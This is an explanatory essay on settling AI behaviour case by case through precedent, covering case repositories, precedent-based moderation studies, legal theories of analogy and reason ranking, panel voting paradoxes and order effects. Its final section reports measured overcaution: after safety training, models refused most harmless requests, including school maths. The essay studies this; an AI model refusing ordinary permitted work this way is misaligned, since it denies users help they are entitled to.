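The numbers here are only an illustration, and nobody measured them on a real system. Suppose a developer has two safeguards against false accusations by its chatbot. It can make the chatbot refuse more questions about named people (x), or it can have staff check more of the replies (y). The more it does of one, the less it needs of the other:

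x = 1 − cy and y = 1 − cx

The number c is the strength of the link. We start with no checking (y = 0), set x correctly for that y, then set y correctly for the new x, and keep alternating.

| Revision | c = 0.5 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| y | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| y | 0.63 | −1.63 |
| x | 0.69 | 3.44 |
| y | 0.66 | −4.16 |

With c = 0.5, both settings approach 0.67, where neither needs to change, but with c = 1.5 they diverge. If y is too high by some amount, the next x will be too low by c times that amount, so errors shrink when c is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. Every step in the right-hand column is correct given the step before, so the competence of whoever takes the steps makes no difference.

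Even when c = 1.5, a balanced pair exists at x = y = 0.4. Solving the two equations together would find it immediately, but successive adjustment never reaches it.

A developer cannot check fewer than zero replies. If neither setting can fall below zero, the process with c = 1.5 stops at once, with x = 1 and y = 0. If the developer instead starts from x = 0 and sets the checking first, the process stops at x = 0 and y = 1. With a strong link, the developer ends up using only the safeguard that was set first.

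### Ten weakly linked settings

Suppose there are ten settings, and each should equal 1 minus 0.15 times the sum of the other nine. Two settings joined by a link as weak as 0.15 would settle near 0.87 after three or four revisions, and anyone who examined the ten in pairs would probably call them independent. When all ten are linked, the balanced value of each is about 0.43.

Suppose ten separate bodies control one setting each, and all of them revise once a month using last month's figures. They start at zero and all move to 1. Each body then sees the other nine at 1, multiplies 9 by 0.15 to get 1.35, and moves to −0.35. The following month they all go to 1.47, and then to −0.99. The swings grow because 9 × 0.15 exceeds 1. (With a floor at zero they would flip between 1 and 0 for ever.)

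If one body revises the same ten settings in turn, using the latest figures each time, it sets the first at 1, the second at 0.85, the third at 0.72, and the tenth at 0.23. After the second round, all ten are between 0.34 and 0.50, and after the fourth, each is within 0.01 of the balanced value. Mathematicians call the simultaneous method Jacobi iteration and the turn-by-turn method Gauss–Seidel.

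So someone answering question 3 should add up the weak links instead of looking only for a strong one. Who decides also matters, largely because it affects the order of the decisions. Ten bodies would have succeeded if they had waited for one another, while a single body would have failed if it had changed everything at once using old figures. Smaller steps can also help. If the ten bodies still act simultaneously but each moves only halfway to its target, they go to 0.5, then 0.41, then 0.43. This gives some support to the incrementalist judge who prefers a small order to a large one.

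A tribunal that never revisits its decisions would stop after the first round. It would decide each of ten identical claims correctly in light of those before it, but leave the first claimant with more than four times as much as the last. Critics who complain that health care rulings allow queue jumping are objecting to a similar unfairness.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the example, everyone knows the equations, but a real arbitrator has to guess how strong the links are and may find out only after several bad rulings. The example's list of settings also stays the same, whereas a yes to question 1 means each ruling can bring in new people with new claims. The links in the example are all equal and proportional, and none snaps like a strand of a spider web. Its parties also don't exaggerate in one round to get a better result in the next.

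The settings can also take any value, but a Renoir can't be divided between two museums. With indivisible things, changing one at a time can miss a better division. Moving the Renoir alone might make the division worse, and so might moving the Cézanne and the Bellows, even though exchanging the first for the other two would please both museums. Finding that exchange requires considering all three paintings together.

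A settled arrangement can also be a bad one. In a comment on the Club Troppo post, Paul Frijters objects that social systems do react to changes, but not always for the better. Ten settings that each maximised the developer's profit could settle just as neatly as ten that protected the public.

### A dead father and a quiet street

After a man dies, his son pays a company for a chatbot that imitates the father, based on years of family messages. The man's daughter finds the chatbot unbearable and wants the company to shut it down. The son's comfort, the daughter's distress and what the father would have wanted all matter.

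The same few people gain or lose under any likely ruling, and the ruling doesn't use up anything another family needs. The right answer doesn't depend on what other families decide. Both sides can argue about questions of principle, such as whether the father consented and whether the son may use messages the father sent to his daughter. An arbitrator can suspend the chatbot instead of deleting it, so that a mistake can be reversed. The case may be painful to decide, but it is easy to assign to a hearing, and after several similar cases a tribunal would have the beginnings of a rule.

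In the second conflict, a navigation app's AI has begun sending drivers down a quiet residential street because it saves each of them a few minutes, and the residents want it to stop. A complete ban would push the cars onto the next street, while a ban during school hours would affect different drivers and perhaps a different street. Road space is shared, and how much traffic this street should take depends on how much the others are taking. The answer to each of the first three questions is therefore yes.

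The answer to question 4 is mixed. The residents can argue from principle that no app should send through-traffic past a school when children are leaving, and a tribunal could set that as a minimum. But no principle determines how much of the remaining traffic the street should take. A body that can adjust the whole network, such as the city's traffic department, is better placed to decide that.

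The answer to question 5 is mostly yes, because the developer can change the routes overnight. However, people who buy houses on a newly quiet street will soon start to rely on the quiet. The department can therefore try a change on one street, count the cars on the others, and adjust those next. If ten districts each gave the app their own orders on the same morning, based on last month's counts, traffic could swing back and forth between them.

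## Running a case-by-case process for AI behaviour

The dispute over the dead father's chatbot suits case-by-case settlement, but the first arbitrator to hear one like it would have no precedents to follow. Courts can wait decades for cases to arrive, but a developer whose model answers millions of people a day needs decided cases much sooner, so it has to produce them deliberately. Researchers at the University of Washington have worked out a four-step method for this: collect some realistic cases, ask experts which features matter, generate variations, and have members of the public judge them. Whoever decides a new case then retrieves similar past cases, marks which of them apply, and makes a decision.

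### Building a case repository

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the first four steps, which they meant to complement written principles. They tried the process on legal advice, with funding from an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI.

They use "case" to mean a question that someone might ask an AI system. They collected 33 seed cases, many from a Reddit legal advice forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users says the company sells user data and runs ads, and asks what its legal strategy should be.

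In August 2023 the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, including lawyers from the US and the UK and two law students. The experts judged five kinds of reply to each question rather than writing model answers. The replies were a warning that the question may break the content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer that cites relevant laws, and a follow-up question. The experts said which kinds they would be happy for a member of the public to receive, and which facts about the case led them to that view. Feng and colleagues call these facts key dimensions. For the game company, they included where it operated, whether any of its users were minors, and what kind of data it collected. The workshops produced 28 dimensions in all, according to Feng and colleagues' poster on the project.

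A dimension is a reason for distinguishing one case from another. Lawyers usually discover such reasons only when a dispute depends on them, but the workshops collected them in advance.

The researchers then had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rewrite the seed cases along one dimension at a time. For example, they asked for three versions of the game company's question that varied the advertisers' behaviour. In the model's versions, the advertisers collected no data, collected data separately, or shared the data they collected with the company. The rest stayed much the same, so if people judge the versions differently, the advertisers' behaviour is the likely reason. The same technique would have helped the arbitrator in the builder's case. By comparing versions in which the builder complained a month earlier, a day earlier or never, the arbitrator could have learned whether the ignored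 complaint was essential before hearing from a complainant who had never contacted the developer.

In the fourth step, paid members of the public see a case with one reply of each kind. They rate each reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit the generated cases, since language models sometimes add details that make no sense. Feng and colleagues had designed this step but not yet carried it out, and they were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough judgments. The workshops therefore show that experts can say which features matter, but they don't show whether the public would agree about the replies.

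The rating questions also leave out third parties. The advice to the game company affects the players whose data the company sells, but neither question about harm mentions them. Like the builder, these players are not talking to the chatbot. A developer that wants judgments from the affected public would have to ask about harm to third parties and recruit some of them as raters.

### Deciding a new case from old ones

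Two members of the same group, Chen and Zhang, designed and tested the remaining steps in *Case Law Grounding* (2025). A program first converts each case into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A computer can then find the 15 past cases closest to the new one.

A person or a language model goes through these cases and marks each as a precedent or as not applying. Marking a case as not applying amounts to distinguishing it. Chen and Zhang did not ask for reasons, because writing them takes a lot of work. As a result, later decision-makers can see which cases someone relied on, but not why.

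The decision itself is a count. Suppose a moderator is considering a comment on an online forum and marks five past comments as precedents. If moderators removed three of them and kept two, the new comment goes. In a tie, the precedent closest to the new case decides, and if the moderator marks no precedents at all, the closest of the 15 retrieved cases decides. The precedents are binding, in the sense that the moderator cannot overrule the count. (A court would treat a three-to-two split as a reason to think harder, as Chen and Zhang acknowledge.)

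This is case-by-case settlement without a hearing, since the person who wrote the comment has no chance to argue that it should stay.

### The test against written guidelines

Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. In one, 35 people from three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments posted in their own community. In the other, 60 people recruited through a survey platform rated the toxicity of social media posts on a scale from 1 to 5. One group of these raters had been targets of toxic posts, and the other had only seen them. Some participants in each group worked from past cases and others from written guidelines. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, did both tasks with cases and with guidelines.

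The table shows how much more accurate the decisions were with binding precedents than with guidelines, in percentage points.

| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Saw toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Saw toxic posts and was a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

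Four of the five groups improved significantly, both with people and with the model. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where users describe personal conflicts and ask whether they were in the wrong.

Accuracy here means agreement with what Chen and Zhang call ground truth. For the Reddit comments, this was what the moderators had done. For the toxic posts, it was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. If a moderator had removed a harmless comment out of spite, removing it would count as the correct answer.

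The precedents came from the same moderators and raters as the ground truth, so a method that copies past decisions had an advantage. This is not a problem for a developer that wants consistency, which is much of the point of precedent. But the test cannot show that the decisions were fairer or wiser than those based on guidelines.

After marking the precedents, the participants who worked from cases also gave their own verdict on each comment, and they were free to ignore the count. In the four groups that improved, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the guidelines, so looking at relevant examples was not enough. These participants seem to have been better at recognising that two comments were alike than at deciding what should happen to either.

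The results were reversed for r/AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts beat the guidelines by 20.0 points. Chen and Zhang suspect that the forum's leniency played a part, because its moderators tend to let doubtful comments stand, including stories they think are invented. Leniency might explain why binding precedents added little, but it doesn't explain why free verdicts did so well. Chen and Zhang tested free verdicts only with people, because the precedents would not all fit into one request to the model.

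The samples were small, with only ten comments from r/Coronavirus and twenty from r/Games. About three people judged each comment, so a gain of 23.3 points on ten comments is roughly seven more correct judgments out of thirty. Four groups showed similar gains, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the individual figures are rough. GPT-4 Turbo is also long out of date, and a newer model might make better use of both guidelines and cases.

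Chen and Zhang also tested whether a decision-maker needs 15 past cases by dropping the more distant ones and measuring accuracy again. They found no consistent relationship between the number of cases and accuracy. In some groups accuracy levelled off after three or five cases, while in r/Games it was still rising at ten. Very short lists gave erratic results, partly because sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the right outcome, so the decision-maker couldn't reach it by following any of them. Since nobody can measure accuracy in ordinary use, it is safer to retrieve too many cases than too few.

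### Agreeing on the outcome but not the reason

Building a repository from public judgments assumes that people with different values will often agree about particular cases. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argues that legal systems depend on such agreement. He calls it "incompletely theorized" because people accept a result and a narrow reason for it without agreeing on any deeper principle. For example, one person wants to protect endangered species because humans have duties to nature, another because ecosystems depend on them, and a third because an obscure plant may yield a medicine. All three can support the same ruling against a developer who wants to drain a marsh.

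Sunstein quotes Justice Stephen Breyer on why the US Sentencing Commission relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scheme of punishments. Breyer said the Commission couldn't work one out because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. He suggested asking some friends to rank all crimes by how much punishment each deserves, and predicted that their lists would not match.

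People can also agree on a principle and disagree about cases. In Sunstein's example, people who all think murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. Principles for AI often have the same problem. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be helpful and fair, but the tenant and the landlord will disagree about whether that includes revealing the landlord's conviction.

Sunstein thinks agreement on cases suits judges because they have to decide many disputes quickly and keep working together. It also lets them rule against people without attacking their deepest beliefs. In the builder's case, one member of a panel might hold the developer responsible because it could have prevented the error most cheaply, and another because a false accusation is an insult to a person's dignity. Both can sign a ruling that the developer ignored a complaint. Their disagreement will matter only if someone complains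 about an error that no one could have prevented at a reasonable cost, and the ruling is little help in predicting how the panel would decide that case.

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) proposes that AI developers look for agreements of this kind, for two reasons. First, general principles are vague. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly excludes cars but leaves people arguing about bicycles and ambulances. The word "fair" is much more open to interpretation, and a model told to be fair fills in the meaning from its training data. Second, voting on principles favours majorities. When Anthropic asked members of the public to help write a constitution for a model, it chose principles by majority vote, although substantial minorities disagreed with some of them.

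Under Caputo's procedure, participants choose a principle such as fairness, a language model generates examples of it in practice, and the participants say which examples match what they meant. Researchers then look for cases where people who chose different principles reached the same answer. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a longer 2025 article, Caputo suggests that the treatment of minors online might be one such case. People may agree that a service should treat a child differently from an adult, even if they disagree about why.

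Caputo's procedure is better than averaging people's ratings, because ratings can be averaged even when people disagree. If half of a group rates a post 1 for toxicity and the other half rates it 5, Chen and Zhang's method of setting the ground truth gives 3, which nobody chose. Caputo's procedure would show that the group had no agreement to record.

Caputo admits that the proposal is untested. Language models might generate mostly ordinary examples of fairness and miss the strange ones that cause disputes. Some conflicts really are about higher values, and someone also has to decide which agreements count as precedents. When writing the longer article, Caputo noted that nobody had yet used the Washington group's approach to train a model. (Caputo has since begun working with the group.)

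### Which similarities matter

In *Analogical Reasoning*, Sunstein (2021) breaks an analogy into five steps. An earlier case has certain features, a new case shares some of them, the law treats the earlier case in a certain way, some principle explains why, and the new case falls under the same principle. He thinks finding the principle is the hardest step. The builder and the dentist were both harmed by false statements and both complained to the developer, but they also both work with their hands. We need some idea of why the builder won to know that the complaint matters and the manual work doesn't.

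A serious objection to deciding by analogy is that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so people need a theory of which similarities are relevant, and analogy cannot supply one. If they must first agree on a theory, they lose the main advantage of deciding case by case, which is that they can reach decisions without such agreement.

Sunstein raised this objection himself, and Caputo's longer article sets out his replies. One is that general theories are no safer. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld forced sterilisation by appealing to the public welfare. Sunstein argues that Holmes went wrong by reasoning from this broad principle without testing it against the narrower principles behind the precedents he cited. Sunstein's deeper reply is that firm judgments about particular cases should take priority over theories. Judges find narrow principles that fit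 those judgments, test them on further cases, and revise those that do not fit. They therefore develop a theory of relevant similarity from the cases, without having to agree on one first. In later work Sunstein conceded that this does not fully solve the problem, because someone choosing between two analogies still has to judge which principle is better.

Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, argue that analogy starts with noticing a similarity, and that what people notice depends on their knowledge and training. If they are right, it matters a great deal who marks the precedents, and Chen and Zhang's decision to recruit regular users of each forum looks sensible.

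Their method also has a computer select cases by similarity before a person judges whether they apply. The comic story about the politician going to jail resembles the false report about the builder, so the computer would probably retrieve it, and a person could then mark it as not applying. It is harder to correct the computer when it misses a relevant case. Suppose a hotel told a developer that its chatbot was quoting the wrong room prices, and the developer ignored the complaint. That case may depend on the same principle as the builder's, but its subject matter is so different that the computer might never retrieve it.

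In the repository project, the experts' dimensions largely determine which similarities the public considers. Caputo objects that this limits the possible meanings to those that occur to one group, and would remove the experts from the process. But without them, a language model would have to select from endless possible variations, and Caputo worries that it would stay close to the obvious ones. It may be better to keep the experts and let the public add its own dimensions, which Feng and colleagues' editing step already allows to some extent.

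Language models have become better at selecting relevant precedents. In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, Sunstein (2001) argued that computers could not reason by analogy because they could not identify the principle connecting two cases, though he limited the claim to the technology of the time. GPT-4 Turbo selected precedents well enough to improve on guidelines in four out of five groups. But it only had to label each past case "relevant" or "not relevant", so we cannot tell from this result whether it was using a principle that a judge would accept.

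### Why the results may not carry over

Each decision about whether to keep a comment or how to rate a post is highly independent of the others. Removing one rude comment about a video game does not make the next one more or less rude. The decision doesn't use up anything another user needs, and a moderator can restore the comment the next day. Each item also has its own correct answer, at least by Chen and Zhang's definition, so Chen and Zhang could score it without looking at the others.

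They also fixed the set of precedents in advance and did not add decisions made during the test, so the test could not show what happens as rulings accumulate, even for independent cases.

For an interdependent conflict, following the most similar past case can lead to the wrong ruling. Suppose an arbitrator has ordered the travel assistant to add several hotels with excellent ratings to its list of five recommendations. Another hotel with excellent ratings complains. The computer retrieves the earlier complaints, the arbitrator marks them all as precedents, and the count favours adding the hotel. But the list is full, and adding this hotel may push off one that won its own case last month. The arbitrator has judged the similarities correctly, but the earlier rulings have changed the right answer, and the new complaint doesn't mention them.

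Each case description in the repository could include the current list of five hotels. But a town with 30 hotels has 142,506 possible lists, so close precedents would be rare. The arbitrator would also have to judge whether the whole list was good, which is the kind of decision Fuller gave to a manager.

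## When precedents contradict one another

A case-by-case process can also go wrong in disputes where the ruling in one case doesn't change the right answer in any other. The people deciding the cases may disagree, or the order in which they hear the cases may affect the results. To spot these faults, we need an exact account of what a precedent requires of later decisions. Horty's (2025) book on this question offers one, the reason model, which treats each ruling as a judgment that one reason matters more than another.

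### What one ruling requires of the next

Suppose a developer has a team of reviewers who decide how its chatbot should handle difficult requests, and each ruling binds the later ones. A user who claims to be a nurse asks for the largest safe dose of a painkiller. The user's stated profession is a reason to answer. But earlier in the conversation, the user wrote things that suggest self-harm, which is a reason to refuse. The reviewer rules that the chatbot should refuse because of these signs.

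Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, defines a factor as a relevant fact that favours one side. A ruling consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason for the outcome, which is the factor or factors on the winning side that the reviewer relied on. The ruling ranks this reason above all the factors on the losing side. In the nurse's case, signs of self-harm now outrank the professional context, and so do those signs combined with any further factor favouring refusal.

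A set of precedents is consistent if no two reasons in it each outrank the other. A reviewer who starts from a consistent set may decide a new request either way, as long as the decision keeps the set consistent.

| Request | Reasons to answer | Reasons to refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | professional context | signs of self-harm | refused because of the signs |
| Trainee aged 16 | professional context | signs of self-harm, user is a minor | must refuse |
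| Nurse with a patient who has just taken too much | professional context, emergency | signs of self-harm | may refuse or answer |

The only reason to answer the trainee is the professional context. Relying on it would rank it above the signs, which contradicts the nurse's ruling. In the emergency, the reviewer can treat the nurse's case as different, because nobody has yet weighed the signs against an emergency. But the decision to answer has to rest at least partly on the emergency, because citing only the professional context would contradict the nurse's ruling.

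Lawyers more often describe distinguishing as adding an exception to a rule, as in "refuse when there are signs of self-harm, unless there is an emergency". In an earlier article, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proved that two such models of precedent are equivalent. He argued that courts are best seen as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons.

Developers could give reviewers more or less freedom than this. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two alternatives. Under the result model, the stated reason doesn't matter, and a precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent was. Under the strict model, a precedent binds whenever its reason is present, so the reviewer would have to refuse in the emergency too.

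### Building a machine's norms from small decisions

Canavotto and Horty, working with Eric Pacuit, want to use this kind of precedent to give machines their norms. Canavotto summarises the project in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a report on a 2023 seminar by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues. Different people decide particular cases as they arise, and their decisions add up to a body of norms, so nobody has to write a complete moral code in advance. One application the researchers discuss is a robot childminder, which could learn from parents' decisions about their own children.

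The approach should also make a machine's decisions easier to understand. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, cite Canavotto and Horty on the main weakness of systems that learn norms by training, which is that nobody can be sure what norms they have learned or how to make their decisions intelligible. A chatbot that followed the reviewers' ranking could explain its refusal of the trainee by tracing it to the nurse's case, where a reviewer ranked signs of self-harm above a professional context, and by noting that the trainee's case has no other reason for answering.

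This would explain only part of the decision. A person or a system must first decide whether a message shows signs of self-harm, and if a language model does this, that step may be as opaque as before. The explanation also doesn't show that the first reviewer was right. Horty co-leads a project that continues work on the idea, *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, which the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) supports until November 2028. It aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can apply and explain.

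### Working with rulings that conflict

Suppose a second reviewer, who has never seen the ruling in the nurse's case, gets an identical request and answers it because of the professional context. The two rulings now rank the signs and the context in opposite orders. Any large repository will probably contain pairs like this. Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, call it unrealistic to assume that a collection of cases starts out consistent.

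When precedents already contradict one another, the original test forbids every decision, because no new decision can make them consistent. Horty suggested instead requiring reviewers to add no new contradictions, and Canavotto worked out the consequences. Under Horty's test, a reviewer always has at least one permitted decision and never has to decide both ways at once.

The reviewer may grant or refuse a third request identical to the nurse's, but must still refuse the trainee. The first ruling ranks the signs above the professional context, with or without the user's age. The second ranks the context above the signs alone, but not above the signs and the age together, so granting the trainee's request would create a new contradiction. The two reviewers' disagreement therefore affects fewer cases than one might expect.

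Canavotto also found a practical way to check whether a decision is permitted. Checking directly would mean comparing more than a trillion pairs of reasons if there were 20 factors on each side. Canavotto's method needs at most 1,500 comparisons for 500 past rulings on each side.

This keeps a contradiction from spreading but doesn't settle which ruling to follow. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) uses the rank of each court and the date of each decision to choose. A precedent stops binding later courts once a court with the power to overrule it does so. It also doesn't bind if the court that decided it didn't know about a precedent it should have followed (lawyers call this deciding *per incuriam*). On this view, the second reviewer's ruling should not count, because the nurse's ruling was binding and the reviewer didn't know about it.

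Di Florio and colleagues allow decisions made on the same day or in the same week to count as simultaneous, because neither court could have read the other's reasons. Courts rarely make conflicting decisions this close together, but hundreds of reviewers working at once for a developer will do so constantly. A senior panel could compare each week's rulings and overrule one when two conflict. Reviewers can use rank and date to tell which ruling to follow, but the senior panel still has to work out which one is right.

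Alcaraz and colleagues instead give each reason a numerical weight and have a program estimate the weights from decided cases. In tests with 50 reasons and 200 training cases, the program was right about 90% of the time on new cases. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when each training case had a 40% chance of having its correct answer replaced with a random one. However, the data were entirely synthetic. Giving every reason the same weight already produced 62% to 73% accuracy, so much of the success came from knowing which reasons counted for and against each action.

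With such weights, a chatbot could handle the emergency by adding up the reasons on each side. Under the reason model, the question stays open until a person decides it. Having a person decide is probably worth the delay when a user may be at risk of self-harm.

### Three reviewers and one rule

A panel can contradict itself even on its first case. Suppose the developer's rule is to refuse a request if the content is harmful and the user has no legitimate need for it. Three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Carla, each apply the rule correctly to the same request.

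| | Is the content harmful? | Does the user lack a legitimate need? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Three reviewers might apply a rule that requires refusal when the content is harmful and the user has no legitimate need. If one majority finds the content harmful and a different majority finds no legitimate need, the rule requires a refusal. But two of the three reviewers would answer, because each rejects one of those findings. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, and it can arise even when no reviewer makes a mistake.

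Ben and Carla accept the same result for different reasons, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein values. But a majority of the panel rejects each reason.

The panel could vote on each condition and let the rule determine the outcome. It would then refuse, and later reviewers would have clear findings to follow. But two reviewers would have to sign a result they think is wrong. The procedure also rewards dishonest voting. If Ben cares mostly about the outcome, he can vote that the content is harmless, and the panel will answer the request.

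The panel could instead vote only on the outcome and answer the request. Most members would be satisfied, but the panel would have no reason on record that both fits the rule and has majority support. Under the reason model, a ruling without a reason cannot become a precedent. The panel could limit the decision to this request, but then it would not guide the next panel.

The panel could also require unanimity on each condition before the chatbot refuses. That removes the paradox, because a panel that is unanimous on both conditions also agrees on the outcome. But one dissenter can then force the chatbot to answer, even if the other two reviewers think both conditions hold. Reversing the default would give a dissenter the same power to force a refusal.

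The panel could also let Ana decide alone, which guarantees a coherent ruling but ignores what the other two noticed. Or the three could discuss the case for longer. Carla may know something about the content that would change Ben's mind, but discussion takes time and they may still disagree.

If the ruling is meant to guide thousands of later answers, voting on the conditions is usually worth the effort. *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) shows what recording such findings adds, using the example of a child, Emma, who folded her clothes but threw toys on the floor, and was inattentive at school. Her parent Jo decides that Emma behaved well at home and badly at school, and that good behaviour at home matters more, so Emma can have ice cream. Her brother Max made his bed but interrupted his teacher. If Jo's findings about home and school count as precedent,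 the other parent, Jack, must give Max ice cream too. If the record links the ice cream only to the clothes, the toys and the inattention, Jack can refuse, because nobody has compared making a bed with interrupting a teacher.

The legal computing researcher Trevor Bench-Capon objects that such intermediate findings are often categories invented by the people who build the models, with no standing in law. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about the areas of law he has in mind, but they are interested in reasoning about norms more generally. His objection has less force against Ana, Ben and Carla's panel, because the developer's rule itself names harm and legitimate need.

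### How the order of cases shapes the rule

Under a system of precedent, the cases that arrive first can shape the rule for all the others, an effect called path dependence. Suppose the nurse's and the trainee's cases are both still undecided. A lenient reviewer, who thinks a professional context outweighs signs of self-harm, reviews the nurse's request. A cautious reviewer, who thinks the opposite, reviews the trainee's.

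If the nurse's request comes first, the lenient reviewer answers it because of the professional context. The cautious reviewer can still refuse the trainee, but the reason must include the trainee's age, because signs of self-harm alone no longer outweigh the professional context. The resulting rule is to answer professionals who show signs of self-harm unless they are minors.

If the trainee's request comes first, the cautious reviewer refuses it because the trainee shows signs of self-harm. This precedent ranks those signs above the professional context, so the lenient reviewer has to refuse the nurse's request. The chatbot then refuses every professional who shows such signs, unless there is some further reason to answer. The requests and the reviewers' opinions are the same as before.

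The difference arises because the cautious reviewer gave a broader reason than the trainee's case needed. If reviewers had to cite every factor on the winning side, the refusal would rest on both the signs and the age, and the nurse's case would stay open. But each ruling would then guide fewer later decisions. This rule also wouldn't help if the two reviewers received identical requests, because whoever ruled first would still bind the other.

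### Whether distinguishing improves the rule

Later reviewers can limit the effect of a bad early ruling by distinguishing new cases from it. Suppose 100 requests have both a professional context and signs of self-harm. The chatbot should answer 30 of them, because the user really is treating a patient, and refuse the other 70. A ruling to refuse them all would be wrong in 30 cases.

A later reviewer makes an exception for users who describe a patient's symptoms. Suppose the exception covers 28 of the 30 genuine cases and 10 of the other 70. The chatbot now wrongly refuses 2 users and wrongly answers 10, so its errors fall from 30 to 12.

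Another reviewer might make an exception for users who write in confident medical language. If half of each group writes this way, the chatbot wrongly refuses 15 users and wrongly answers 35, and its errors rise to 50. Counting errors equally understates the harm of this exception, because giving a dose to someone at risk is worse than refusing a nurse. The reason model permits both exceptions if reviewers treat the new fact as a reason to answer. It requires them to be consistent with earlier rulings but doesn't require the new distinction to be useful.

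Reviewers who disagree can sometimes correct each other. Suppose a cautious reviewer narrows the medical-language exception by refusing users who never mention a patient. If that prevents 30 of the 35 wrong answers and only 1 of the 15 right ones, errors fall to 21, fewer than under the original ruling. The lenient reviewer had a poor reason for the first exception, but that exception led the cautious reviewer to check whether users mentioned a patient, which both had overlooked.

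This correction requires reviewers to see both refused and answered requests. A nurse who gets a refusal may complain, but a user at risk who gets the dose probably won't. If reviewers hear only from people the chatbot refused, they will keep adding exceptions in favour of answering and will never see the 35 requests it should have refused, so the developer has to send them a sample of answered requests as well.

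### Telling these faults from interdependence

The rulings conflict because the reviewers rank reasons differently, the panel's problem comes from combining votes, and the order of cases matters because early rulings bind later ones. None of these faults makes a conflict interdependent. Whether the chatbot should give the nurse a dose doesn't depend on what it tells the trainee.

One way to tell the difference is to imagine a single reviewer with settled views and plenty of time who decides each request separately. This reviewer would not contradict earlier rulings, would have no votes to combine, and would reach the same decisions in any order. But they would still struggle with the hotels competing for the travel assistant's five recommendations.

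The remedies differ too. A senior panel can overrule the nurse's ruling if it was a mistake, without taking anything from another user. But if a tribunal gives ten linked claimants unequal shares because it heard their claims one after another, it can't correct the last share without reopening the others.

A developer that confuses the two problems might see contradictory rulings about drug doses and hand the whole subject to a policy team, when it only needed a way to overrule bad decisions. Or it might find no contradictions in its rulings about hotels and wrongly assume that the process was working. Six rulings that each add a hotel because of its excellent ratings are consistent under the reason model, even though the list has room for only five.

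## When a ruling on one case changes a model's other behaviour

A senior panel can overturn the ruling on the nurse's request without other users losing anything, but only if the correction is limited to similar requests. Court rulings are usually limited in this way because people read them and decide whether they apply to other cases, so a ruling about a railway crossing doesn't change how the judge decides divorces.

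A ruling can also spread to other cases through training. Training a model on the nurse's case adjusts its parameters, the numbers it uses to compute every answer. This may change what the chatbot tells a vet about a dog's painkillers, or a pupil about fractions, before anyone can consider whether those requests differ from the nurse's. Such a change in behaviour on other requests is called spillover.

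A developer can instead store the ruling as text outside the model and have the model look it up when a similar request arrives, as in Chen and Zhang's method. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the developer can withdraw the ruling by deleting the text. But the search may miss the ruling, or the model may misapply it, so a developer that wants dependable behaviour has a reason to train the ruling into the model.

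### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how training a model to refuse harmful requests affects its responses to harmless ones. They started with a version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, that someone had altered to refuse very little. They trained it to refuse harmful requests, and mixed in about 22,000 ordinary questions with helpful answers to keep it useful. Before the training, the model complied with at least 80% of the harmful requests in each of three tests. Afterwards it complied with fewer than 2%, but it also refused most harmless requests.

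| Harmless requests | Refused before training | Refused after training with 22,000 ordinary questions | Refused after training with 248 matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Questions that resemble harmful ones | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| School maths | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries | 1% | 99% | 5% |

For the last column, Xue and colleagues replaced the ordinary questions with 248 harmless ones that closely resembled the harmful requests in the training set. One harmful request was for a way to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents, and its harmless counterpart was for a legal way to get documents out of a filing cabinet. A lawyer would call the counterpart a distinguished case. Training on it shows the model where the ruling stops, and 248 such examples helped far more than 22,000 unrelated ones. The drawback was that between 2% and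 8% of harmful requests now got through.

The refusals declined slowly as requests became less like the training examples. In a version of the training that gave most of the weight to harmless examples, the model refused 71% of the harmless partner requests. It still refused 45% of them after a rewrite made them much vaguer, such as a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

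The amount of spillover also depends on the model. The same training with ordinary questions made a Qwen model refuse 30% of the school maths rather than 96%. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) suggests that one cause is the model's original training. It tested models that had learned two simple copying tasks. Training them to refuse one task made them refuse the other far more often if their original training had balanced the two. A developer therefore can't predict the spillover from the ruling alone and has to measure it on the model it will release.

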